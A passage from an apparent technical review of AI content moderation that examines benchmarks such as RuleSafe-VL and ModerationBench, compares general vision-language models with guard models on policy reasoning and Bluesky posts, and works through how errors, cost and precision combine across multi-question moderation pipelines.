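The quality of the explanations is still modest. Three people rated each explanation in a sample from ExPO-HM on how well it helped a reader understand why the meme was hateful or harmless. The average was 2.2 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for standard reinforcement learning. The raters also found that every ExPO-HM verdict followed logically from its explanation. But a wrong verdict can follow logically from a mistaken description of the picture, so a reviewer who handles an appeal has to check the explanation against the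 image.

It is difficult to train a model to both explain its verdicts and judge accurately, partly because training for one can interfere with the other. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports that this interference can leave models that explain their verdicts less accurate than models simply trained on labels. Its method, ProKDA, first teaches the model background knowledge about memes, then teaches it to detect hateful ones, and finally refines how it separates hateful memes from harmless ones.

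A service could also avoid the conflict by taking a direct verdict first and generating an explanation only for flagged images. The threshold would still use the direct score, and the model wouldn't have to reason about the other images. However, an explanation written afterwards may give a reason that had nothing to do with the flag, and a hateful meme that the direct verdict missed would stay unflagged. Memes with an implied meaning would need reasoning before the verdict, and averaging the direct and reasoned scores would be worth testing on them.

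## RuleSafe-VL: testing each step of a policy decision

Most of the experiments so far scored only the final verdict, and a correct verdict is weak evidence that a model applied the policy. Suppose a policy bans pictures of bleeding wounds unless they teach first aid, and someone posts a photograph of a cut hand with instructions for stopping the bleeding. The right label is "allowed", which a model may reach by applying the exception or by overlooking the wound. A model that overlooked the wound will also allow the same photograph when someone posts it as a joke, which the policy bans.

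Wrong steps can go unnoticed in a longer policy too. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) analyzed a text moderation policy clause by clause and found that a wrong answer about one clause does not always change the combined verdict.

*RuleSafe-VL*, which Lu, Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore scores the steps separately. The researchers collected 186 statements about nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from public policies, including those of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They dropped unsuitable statements and merged overlapping ones, which left 24. They then split these into 93 atomic rules, each a condition that can be checked on its own, and recorded 92 relations between the rules. The benchmark applies the rules to 2,166 cases, each an image with some text.

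### From a sentence to a graph

An atomic rule can concern content (what the post shows), context (such as the audience) or justification (the purpose of the post). Four relations describe how one rule affects another. The examples here are invented.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | One condition must hold before another rule applies | The ban on fight scenes applies only if the post praises the violence |
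| Threshold | One condition makes another rule stricter or looser | On children's pages, a wound counts even if it isn't bleeding |
| Override | One condition cancels another rule's usual result | A post may show a bleeding wound if it teaches first aid |
| Independent | Neither rule affects the other | The policy bans drug sales and also bans weapon sales |

Take the sentence "Posts must not show a bleeding wound, unless they teach first aid; on children's pages, any open wound counts." Its graph has three rules and two relations:

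- content: the post shows a bleeding wound
- justification: the post teaches first aid, with an override relation to the wound rule
- context: the page is for children, with a threshold relation to the wound rule

As an aggregation rule, this becomes:

open wound AND (bleeding OR children's page) AND NOT first aid

The sentence is ambiguous about whether the first-aid exception also covers children's pages. The formula treats those pages as covered, and a model that writes the formula could do the same without anyone noticing.

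In real policies, an exception is usually a justification that overrides a content rule. This is true of 30 of the 31 override relations in the benchmark.

### Four tasks and ten models

Lu and colleagues tested each model on four tasks:

1. **Rules.** The model receives the image, its text, the policy and a list of atomic rules, and names the rules that the case activates.
2. **Relations.** The model receives only the policy and its atomic rules, without a case, and names the relations between the rules.
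3. **Sufficiency.** The model decides whether a case is decidable or underdetermined, meaning that missing context could change the outcome.
4. **Resolution.** The model learns the audience and purpose of an underdetermined post, and decides whether it complies with the policy.

The main measure is again macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible answers. For example, Gemini 3.1 recognised 90.4% of the decidable cases about dangerous behaviour but only 13.2% of the underdetermined ones. If there were 250 cases of each kind, which fits the published scores, it labelled 443 cases decidable, 226 of them correctly, for an F1 of 65.2. It labelled the other 57 underdetermined, 33 of them correctly, for an F1 of 21.5. Its macro-F1 was therefore 43.4, lower than the score of about 50 expected from tossing a coin.

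The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100, except in the last column, which shows the share of cases that the model resolved correctly under every context it was given.

| Model | Relations | Rules | Sufficiency | Resolution | Every context right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 56.8 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7% |
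| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 35.8 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35.2 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 | 63.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.3 | 58.4 | 60.1 | 53.7 | 23.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 6.6 | – | 45.6 | – | – |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 4.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8% |
| Two human experts, average | 86.7 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2% |

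The experts worked on a sample of 450 cases. GuardReasoner-VL has gaps because its answers didn't fit the required format.

Models were better at recognising what a post shows than why someone posted it. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 82.8 on content rules and 67.4 on justifications. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, because it defines a rule as activated if the post is "relevant" to its conditions, whereas the labels require evidence that the conditions are met. For example, a picture of a cut hand is relevant to a first-aid exception even if nothing suggests that the post teaches first aid.

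Relations were harder for most models. LLaVAGuard, which was trained for moderation, scored highest on content rules (83.7) but only 4.7 on relations, so skill at spotting harmful content doesn't carry over to reading a policy. Part of the difficulty comes from the prompt, which introduces a relation as something that "affects" another rule. A model could reasonably leave out pairs of rules that don't affect each other, and six of the seven open models scored zero on these independent relations.

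The case labels began as provisional judgments by GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. Experts settled the 1,161 cases where the two models' judgments differed, but audited only 300 of the cases where they matched, so the labels may still contain mistakes that both models made.

### Recognising that something is missing

The sufficiency scores don't show that the models have opposite tendencies. In the table below, the first two columns give the published recall, averaged over the three policy areas, and the others show how macro-F1 changed with two additions to the prompt.

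| Model | Decidable cases recognised | Underdetermined cases recognised | Change with rules stated | Change with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 25% | −3.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 91% | 8% | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 43% | +3.4 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19% | 87% | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99% | 1% | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53% | 78% | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 58% | +3.1 | −0.8 |
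| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 91% | +5.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 47% | 50% | +1.3 | +1.5 |

The three large commercial models usually treated a case as decidable when it wasn't, while InternVL3.5 usually did the reverse. The prompt probably encouraged the first error, since it tells the model not to choose "underdetermined" merely because some information could theoretically be missing.

Stating the atomic rules and their relations helped eight of the nine models, but by only 2 points on average across all nine. Even this gain may not come from the rules, because the printed prompt that includes them also omits that warning.

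The guidance had no effect on average. Lu and colleagues describe it as asking the model to reason before it answers. The printed prompt includes instructions to consider whether the policy has several conditions and whether they interact, but it also requires a JSON reply with the decision first and a short explanation after it. Unless the model produced hidden reasoning, it wrote none before the decision. The result is therefore evidence against adding hints to a prompt, but we can learn little from it about chain-of-thought.

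Supplying the missing context often failed to change the verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 63.1% of the versions that the policy permits and 71.4% of those it forbids, but it got every version of a case right only 34.7% of the time. If each case had one permitted and one forbidden version, which fits the published scores, Claude gave both the same verdict, and so got exactly one right, in (63.1 − 34.7) + (71.4 − 34.7) = 65.1% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-3B forbade nearly everything, including 97.7% of the permitted versions, so it would score very well on a test that contained only harmful posts.

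### When a model writes the questions

RuleSafe-VL tests the steps of a decision but doesn't compare multi-step questioning with a single prompt. It gives the model even the atomic rules as one list. Its labels would still support such a comparison. A researcher could ask about each rule in a separate query, combine the answers using the experts' graph, and compare the results with verdicts from one prompt containing the same policy.

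The scores on relations matter for multi-step questioning because the method requires turning the policy into questions and a rule for combining the answers. CLUE relies on automatically written precondition chains, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often these are correct. If the chain for the wound policy left out the first-aid exception, the system would block every first-aid picture with a bleeding wound, even if the VLM answered every question correctly. A missing condition did cause GUARDEN's rule on undisclosed advertising to fail almost completely.

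Asking the model again may not expose the error. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". They work at a company with its own rule engine, so they have an interest in the result. Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven cases about spacecraft certification, and ten more attempts at each produced no correct answers. A prompt written to fix the problem reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals. A month later, the model offered under the same name answered most of the seven cases correctly.

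Models also make more mistakes when long policies contain exceptions. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models chatbot conversations and policies of about 20 rules each. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were separate, and in 35.3% when some were exceptions or applied only under certain conditions. Simpler exceptions may be much easier for models to handle. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tested professional situations, models missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly applied one in 1.3%.

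Automatic translation of rules works fairly well but needs checking. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences about who may use which computer records and got 31 wrong. Their system writes each rule back in English and has a language model compare it with the original. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

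Omissions can be a larger problem. Across four policy documents, the system described in *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) covered only 55% to 76% of the passages where people had found rules.

A person can check a chain once, before using it on any images. The wound policy depends on four yes-or-no facts, so a reviewer could read the verdict for all 16 combinations and quickly spot a missing exception. Corrections can also be small. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes legal experts repairing a single question, or the logic that combines the answers, without rebuilding the system. But people make mistakes. The experts tested on relations scored 86.7, and Song and colleagues found that human reviewers easily misjudge an image when a small clause changes the answer. For an important policy, a second reviewer would be worthwhile.

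Asking about an exception separately can reduce wrong flags. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) tested this on 65 Chinese shopping listings, using a policy that bans claims that a product makes people taller unless the claim concerns children's development. When asked one question about the full clause, the model flagged 42 listings, 24 of them wrongly. When asked about the claim and the exception separately, it flagged 20, only five of them wrongly, but it missed three of the 18 violations, all of which the single question had caught. Some loss is unsurprising, because a question about an exception can only remove flags. In one of the three misses, the model gave a probability of 0.51 that the listing concerned children, although the text mentioned none.

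### Allowing "undetermined" as an answer

A yes-or-no question turns that 0.51 into a "yes". Gao and colleagues also allow "unknown" as an answer, and if a clause's path ends without a decision, their system sends the clause to a reviewer.

An unclear answer matters only if it could change the verdict. On an ordinary page, the wound policy would work like this:

| Bleeding wound? | Teaches first aid? | Verdict |
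|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Allowed |
| Yes or unclear | Yes | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Violation |
| Yes | Unclear | Undetermined: find out the purpose |
| Unclear | No | Undetermined: get a clearer image or a human reviewer |
| Unclear | Unclear | Undetermined: check the image first |

A picture without a wound passes immediately, so the system doesn't need to determine the picture's purpose. When the verdict is undetermined, the system can identify which fact is missing and look for it. It could check the page's settings for the audience and the caption for the purpose. If that fails, it could ask the person who posted the picture, although they might falsely claim to be teaching first aid.

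Systems for checking documents already use such answers. Of 396 rule checks on loan applications, the model in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) marked 25 as "missing information" and two as needing manual review.

Offering the answer doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that VLMs rarely declined to answer under ordinary prompts, and that even a simple confidence-based rule did better. The models did decline when the image or text was absent, but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence. Models also differ greatly in how often they use the answer. When Gao and colleagues asked one question about 5,243 text cases, one model answered "unknown" 1,244 times and another never did.

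A service could miss some unclear cases if it treated only yes-probabilities near 0.5 as "unclear". For example, a VLM shown a picture without its caption may give "no" a high probability because nothing in the picture mentions first aid, even though the caption gives first-aid instructions. The question should therefore distinguish evidence against a purpose from a lack of evidence about it.

The policy also needs a default for when nobody can supply the missing context. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), which analyzes automatically written rules for European data protection law, notes that legal reasoning normally assumes an exception doesn't apply until someone establishes that it does. Under that default, an uncaptioned picture of a bleeding wound is a violation. Few pictures would need review, but the service would block some genuine first-aid pictures.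 RuleSafe-VL instead counts such a case as underdetermined, along with the rest of the 58% of its cases in that category. The researchers chose that share on purpose. If anything close to that share of a large social network's images were undetermined, the network could not send them all to a person.

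## ModerationBench and compact guard models: one pass with the full policy

A service that doesn't want to turn its policy into questions can put the full text, including exceptions, into one prompt and let the model work out how the rules interact. RuleSafe-VL's results suggest that models will get some of this wrong. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) measured how well the approach works on real posts from Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

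Bluesky suits such a test because it publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. It sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier that returns 128 scores, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. For example, a score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity leads to the label "porn". Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found that this label usually appears within seconds, while "rude", which depends more on human moderators, has a median delay of 8.4 days. Their annotators agreed with 83.7% of Bluesky's labels. But of the 27 harmful posts the annotators found in a random sample of 1,000, Bluesky had labelled only six.

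### Four sets of posts

ModerationBench, the benchmark that Majumdar's team built, has four sets. The sizes come from the dataset's page, *ModerationBench*.

| Set | Posts | Source | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | Random sample of public posts, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | 1,000 | Posts with a Bluesky label, balanced over nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | 988 | Posts without a label that closely resemble moderated ones | 34.6% |
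| Safe | 1,000 | Posts from verified organisations | 0% |

The random set is the most useful one here, since very few of the earlier experiments used anything like an ordinary stream of posts. It is also the weakest statistically, because only 27 of its 1,000 posts (2.7%) ended up labelled unsafe. Two researchers labelled every post, and a third settled most of the disagreements. On the random set, the first two disagreed about 31 posts, more than the number that ended up unsafe.

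Most of the random posts don't contain an image. Another page for the dataset, also titled *ModerationBench*, lists 320 image and video files for the 1,000 random posts, 978 for the moderated ones and none for the safe ones. Several of the labels, such as "rude" and "threat", apply mainly to text. The benchmark tests the moderation of whole posts, so its scores may not hold for images alone.

### From 242 words to 3,014

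Each prompt contains the post and some version of Bluesky's policy. The model has to choose one of nine harm labels, "other unsafe" or "no moderation", and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Any answer except "no moderation" counts as a flag. There are four versions of the policy:

- the labels with a one-sentence definition each (242 words)
- the labels and the rationale, which is Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words more)
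- the labels and the details, which say what each label covers and what it doesn't (1,198 words more)
- all three parts (3,014 words)

The details can change the verdict on ordinary posts. A model could reasonably flag "This damn bus is late again" under the short definition of "rude", which covers crude language "without constructive purpose", but the details allow crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group. A photograph of a scraped knee might count as "potentially disturbing" under the short definition of graphic media, but the details describe substantial amounts of blood, major wounds that are actively bleeding, and severe gore.

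With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more of the random posts than the annotators did. Adding the details raised F1 and lowered the flagging rate for every model. The rationale helped less consistently. Majumdar and colleagues report that the details roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. On the moderated posts, F1 was already high and barely changed.

Part of this gain may come from flagging fewer posts, as a stricter threshold would. Gemma 4 flagged about 38 random posts with the full policy and had an F1 of 0.52. Suppose it had flagged twice as many with the short definitions and had an F1 of 0.42, so that the full policy raised its F1 by about a quarter. It would then have caught about 21 unsafe posts with the short definitions and 16 with the full policy, while its false alarms fell from about 55 to 22. These counts are only a rough guide because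 they apply the paper's general summary to one model, but they illustrate how F1 can rise even when a model misses more unsafe posts. Requiring higher confidence before flagging a post with the short prompt might have had a similar effect, but the experiment took each verdict from the written label and didn't apply a threshold to the confidence ratings.

The details also resemble the annotators' rules. Under both, strong language is safe if it has no target. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators follow, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft the details from Hive's documentation, and added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report for the labels that people apply. A real service would want its prompt to match its moderators' rules, but this match means the gain came from the right details and not simply from a longer prompt.

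The models didn't seem to use the whole policy either. When the researchers asked for the passages behind each verdict on the moderated posts, half of the policy's 177 rules never appeared in Gemma 4's answers. Some of those rules cover copyright, spam, and similar matters, so this doesn't prove that the model overlooked anything important. Bluesky's policy is also short. Meta's is nearly nine times as long, at 26,298 words. The released prompts, *ModerationPrompts*, include one based on Meta's policy, but the published results cover only Bluesky's.

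### Twenty-four unsafe posts

The models' scores on the random set fit 24 unsafe posts among 988, not 27 among 1,000. For example, the published recall values of 0.67, 0.62 and 0.58 match 16, 15 and 14 posts out of 24. The 12 missing posts were probably videos, which the paper says it does not evaluate. These are the counts with the full policy, worked out from the published precision and recall:

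| System | Unsafe posts caught (of 24) | Safe posts flagged (of 964) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

Recall is measured on only 24 posts, so one post changes it by four points, and the differences between the four models' recall mean very little. A model that catches 16 of the 24 could plausibly have a true recall from 47% to 82%. The false alarms give somewhat better evidence, and Gemini's lead over Gemma comes entirely from having nine fewer of them.

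Majumdar and colleagues say that the best model nearly triples the F1 of Bluesky's own system. That ratio depends on the missing posts. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 unsafe posts in the full sample, all correctly, but only three of the 24 that remained. Its F1 on the full sample would be 2 × 6 / (6 + 27) = 0.36, which is still lower than the models' scores, but by much less.

Bluesky's system is also more cautious than the others in the comparison. It raised no false alarms on these posts, and its fixed cut-offs for Hive's scores go as high as 0.96. Lower cut-offs would have caught more images but wouldn't have helped with rude or threatening text, which Bluesky's human moderators handle.

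The near-moderated set has about 340 unsafe posts, so its figures are more reliable. Gemini caught 87% of them with a precision of 0.80, and Gemma caught 88% with a precision of 0.75. Judging by these figures, Gemini flagged 11% to 12% of the safe posts, compared with about 1% on the random set. Posts that closely resemble forbidden ones are evidently still hard to classify, even with the full policy.

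Open models generally did well. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026) also tested models on Bluesky posts and found that open and proprietary models overlap in accuracy.

### Speed, cost and reasoning

A longer policy slowed the models only a little. On one Nvidia H200 processor, Gemma 4 checked about 61 posts with text and a picture per minute with the short definitions, and about 49 with the full policy. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At 49 a minute, about 53 of these processors could check every post once, and fewer would be enough in practice because text-only posts take less time. By comparison, CLUE with its largest model processed about 850 images a day on four older processors.

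Running the whole benchmark with the full policy cost $40.68 for Gemini and $62.65 for GPT-5.6, or about 1.0 and 1.6 cents per post. Gemini was slightly cheaper with the full policy than with the labels and details alone, because it reasoned less before answering.

Reasoning affects a model's speed much more than the length of the policy does. In the clearest comparison, using the full policy on a post with text and one picture, the version of Qwen3-VL-32B that answers at once took 0.34 seconds and the version that reasons first took 3.22 seconds. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter models took 0.57 seconds without reasoning and 1.26 seconds with it.

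The two best open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, reason before they answer. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.2, which don't, had F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.35. They caught more of the unsafe posts (20 and 21 of the 24) but raised two to four times as many false alarms. The models also differ in age and training, so this is weak evidence that reasoning helps. Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, was among the weaker models in the test.

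### A stronger baseline for the earlier comparisons

These results suggest that a vague question is a weak baseline for testing any multi-step system. UGCG-Guard's baseline had a general definition of unsafe material, and one of CLUE's had no rules. Even the shortest ModerationBench prompt defines nine kinds of harm, and adding detail still improved the results.

The benefit of a long policy may depend on the model, though. In CLUE's tests, replacing the bare question with all 14 rules raised the accuracy of direct answers for two of the four models and lowered it for the other two. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. On ModerationBench, the details helped every model. This suggests newer models make better use of a long policy, although the policies and posts also differed.

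No experiment on ModerationBench compares one prompt with separate queries while holding the model and the policy fixed. The closest is a test in which the prompt replaced the details and rationale with short definitions, ten example posts for each harm label and ten safe examples. The open models could not process all of this at once, so the researchers saved memory by splitting the task into three calls, one each for sexual, graphic and hostile content. This amounted to multi-step questioning with an any-yes rule, under which a post counted as unsafe if any call flagged it.

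With the most typical examples for each label, Gemma 4 caught 22 of the 24 unsafe posts and flagged 48 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.47. In one call with the full policy, it caught 16 unsafe posts and flagged 22 safe ones. Three chances to flag a post would tend to raise both counts, but so would the examples or the loss of the detailed exceptions. The examples came from posts that Bluesky had labelled, and some were probably mislabelled, since annotators rejected about one in six such labels.

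Conveying a policy through examples was slow and expensive. Gemma's speed fell to about 10 posts a minute. The cost of running the benchmark rose to $113 with Gemini and $2,001 with GPT-5.6, and F1 hardly changed for either model. Choosing the examples most similar to each new post, instead of typical ones, raised the average false-positive rate across models on random posts from 13.6% to 28.7%, largely because models flagged many more harmless posts as rude.

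### Nemotron 3.5 and GuardReasoner-VL

All the models so far are general ones. A guard model is trained specifically to judge safety, and it can be small enough to run before every request. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from Nvidia with 4 billion parameters. It judges a user's request, an optional image and an optional reply from an AI assistant against either a built-in list of 24 categories or a policy that the operator supplies. One instruction in the prompt switches reasoning on or off.

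Without reasoning, Nemotron 3.5 returned a complete verdict on a request with an image in 76 milliseconds, compared with 118 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. On VLGuard, a test of requests with images, Nemotron's F1 was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, the general model it was built from. On MM-SafetyBench, the collection of attacks that QGuard's test also used, Nemotron scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.60. Nemotron's false alarm rate varied with the type of image. It flagged 6.0% of harmless questions about scanned documents and 0.1% of those about school diagrams. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.5% of the document questions.

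Singh, Doshi and colleagues compared the two modes only on text with custom policies. These are the F1 scores for four policy areas and five scenarios:

| Policy or scenario | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
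| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Reasoning helped in five cases and hurt in three, and the average F1 is 0.85 with or without it. Reasoning also takes longer, so the developers recommend direct answers where speed matters and reasoning for audits and policy reviews. F1 scores can't show whether reasoning would lower recall under a strict limit on false positives, as it did in the Apple study.

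GuardReasoner-VL always reasons. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 123,000 texts, images and text-image pairs, with reasoning that GPT-4o had written after seeing the correct labels. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on correct verdicts and the length of the reasoning. On 3,295 images without text, the 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 70.8, compared with 43.9 for Qwen2.5-VL, the model it started from. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, which probably helped.

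Most of that gap could come from training on labels rather than from reasoning. Liu, Zhai and colleagues trained a version without reasoning and report that it did worse, but they tested both versions on a mix of text, images and pairs, so the result isn't specific to images.

A second version of GuardReasoner-VL was trained with a tighter limit on the length of its reasoning, which cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average output from 208 tokens to 180. Its overall F1 fell by about one point, but its F1 on images alone fell by six, from 70.8 to 64.8. The 3-billion-parameter model lost four points on images. Longer reasoning may therefore matter more for images than for text in this model, though two pairs of training runs aren't enough to be sure. Both versions write far more than the single word of a direct verdict.

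### Llama Guard and Shieldstral on Bluesky's policy

Nemotron and GuardReasoner-VL both beat the models they started from, but on tests that resembled their training. Majumdar and colleagues tried two other guards on Bluesky's posts and found the opposite. These were Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard that answers one yes-or-no question per call and gives the probability of a yes (*Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026). The counts for the random posts are again calculated from the published rates.

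| Model | Policy | Unsafe posts caught (of 24) | Safe posts flagged (of 964) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 21 | 75 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard scored 0.14 when it judged Bluesky's posts by its own list of harms, and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Adding the policy closed a third of the gap with its base model, Llama 4 Scout, which scored 0.44. The researchers' headline comparison uses the 0.14, which tests Llama Guard on the wrong policy.

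A different threshold can't explain the rest, because Llama Guard both missed more unsafe posts than Llama 4 and flagged more safe ones. It often passed targeted insults and non-sexual nudity even though the policy named both. Meta trained it to check conversations with an AI model, where an insult matters less than a request for dangerous instructions. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed list of harms makes a model hard to steer with a prompt. That is plausible, but Llama Guard is also much smaller, with 12 billion parameters to Llama 4 Scout's 109 billion, and its version of Bluesky's policy left out the rationale.

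Calvi and colleagues had also found that Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 were less effective on images alone, and attributed this to the models' focus on conversations. Their own model, Shieldstral, averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three sets of images, the highest of the guards they compared. On the random posts from Bluesky, Shieldstral missed only one unsafe post but flagged about a third of the safe ones.

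Model size probably contributed to that result too. The researchers say Shieldstral is based on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, but Shieldstral's developers built it on the much smaller Ministral-3B.

Shieldstral was also the only model in the table that judged each post in several calls. It answered ten questions, one per harm label, with the full policy in every call, and flagged the post if the probability of "yes" on any question reached the default threshold of 0.5. This gave it ten chances to flag a safe post by mistake, with no tuning to compensate. On the moderated posts, most of which were unsafe, the same questions and threshold gave an F1 of 0.91, matching Mistral Small.

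## How errors, delay and cost add up over several queries

Shieldstral could flag about a third of Bluesky's safe random posts even if each of its ten questions was fairly accurate. A 3.9% chance of a wrong "yes" on each question would be enough, if the mistakes are independent.

Let $f_i$ be the false-positive rate of question $i$, the share of safe images that get a wrong "yes" to it. A safe image gets through an any-yes rule only if every answer is "no", so the rule's false-positive rate is

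$$F = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i)$$

If an image is flagged when any one of six questions flags it, and each question independently flags 2% of safe images by mistake, the six together wrongly flag 1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4% of safe images. UGCG-Guard's six questions flagged about 12% of safe images without the statement and the gate, so each question may have been wrong only about 2% of the time. To keep the total at 1%, each question could wrongly flag no more than about 0.17% of safe images.

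Recall rises much less if each question covers a different violation. Suppose an image breaks only the rule on weapons, the weapons question catches 80% of such images, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to each of the other five questions 2% of the time. Recall is then 1 − 0.20 × 0.98⁵ = 82%. The extra two points come from images that the system flags for the wrong reason.

A rule that flags an image only if it meets every condition misses more unsafe images as conditions are added. If $r_i$ is the share of unsafe images that get a correct "yes" on condition $i$, recall is the product of the $r_i$. With four conditions at 95% each, recall is 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%.

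In return, false alarms are very rare on images that meet none of the conditions. With a 10% chance of a wrong "yes" on each of the four, the system would flag 0.01% of them. But one wrong "yes" is enough to flag an image that meets three of the conditions, and the system would flag 0.95³ × 0.10 = 8.6% of those. A test set without such near misses would make the rule's false-alarm rate look far lower than it is.

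A gate limits recall to the share of unsafe images it lets through. If it lets through 98% of them and the later questions catch 95% of those, recall is 93%, and perfect later questions would raise it only to 98%. The gate also lowers false positives. If it stops 60% of safe images and the later questions flag 11.4% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is 4.6%.

### When one image causes several mistakes

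These products are correct only if a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. But a dark or blurred picture can easily cause several mistakes at once. The table compares independent mistakes with the two extremes.

| Rule and measure | Mistakes never overlap | Independent mistakes | Mistakes overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes, six questions at 2%: false-positive rate | 12% | 11.4% | 2% |
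| Every condition, four at 95%: recall | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| Gate that passes 98%, questions that catch 95% on their own: recall | 93% | 93.1% | 95% |

Real systems probably fall between the last two columns. Suppose 5% of safe images are confusing and get a wrong "yes" to each question 30% of the time, while the rest get a wrong "yes" about 0.5% of the time. The average is still 2% per question, but the any-yes rule flags 7.4% of safe images instead of 11.4%.

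Overlapping errors help in all three rows because several mistakes fall on the same image, but they hurt when one question is meant to catch unsafe images that another misses. For example, two wordings of one question that each catch 80% of unsafe images would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same images.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten language-model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same answer: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

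Both studies compared different models on the same question. When one model answers different questions about an image, its errors might overlap more, because it misreads the picture in the same way each time, or less, because the questions concern different facts. A service can test this by running its questions on images labelled safe and comparing the share that get at least one yes with the share the formula predicts.

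### Precision when few images are unsafe

If $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

This example assumes 100,000 images with a base rate of 2.7%, as on the random Bluesky posts, and a detector with 91% recall and a 3.1% false-positive rate, close to UGCG-Guard's.

- Unsafe: 2,700 images, of which the detector catches 0.91 × 2,700 = 2,457.
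- Safe: 97,300 images, of which it flags 0.031 × 97,300 = 3,016.
- Precision: 2,457 / (2,457 + 3,016) = 45%.

More than half of the flags are therefore wrong. At the 11.4% false-positive rate of six independent questions, precision would be 18% if recall stayed the same. Reaching 90% precision would require a false-positive rate of 0.28%, meaning the model could wrongly answer "yes" to each of the six questions on only about one safe image in 2,100.

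### Leading questions and a habit of answering yes

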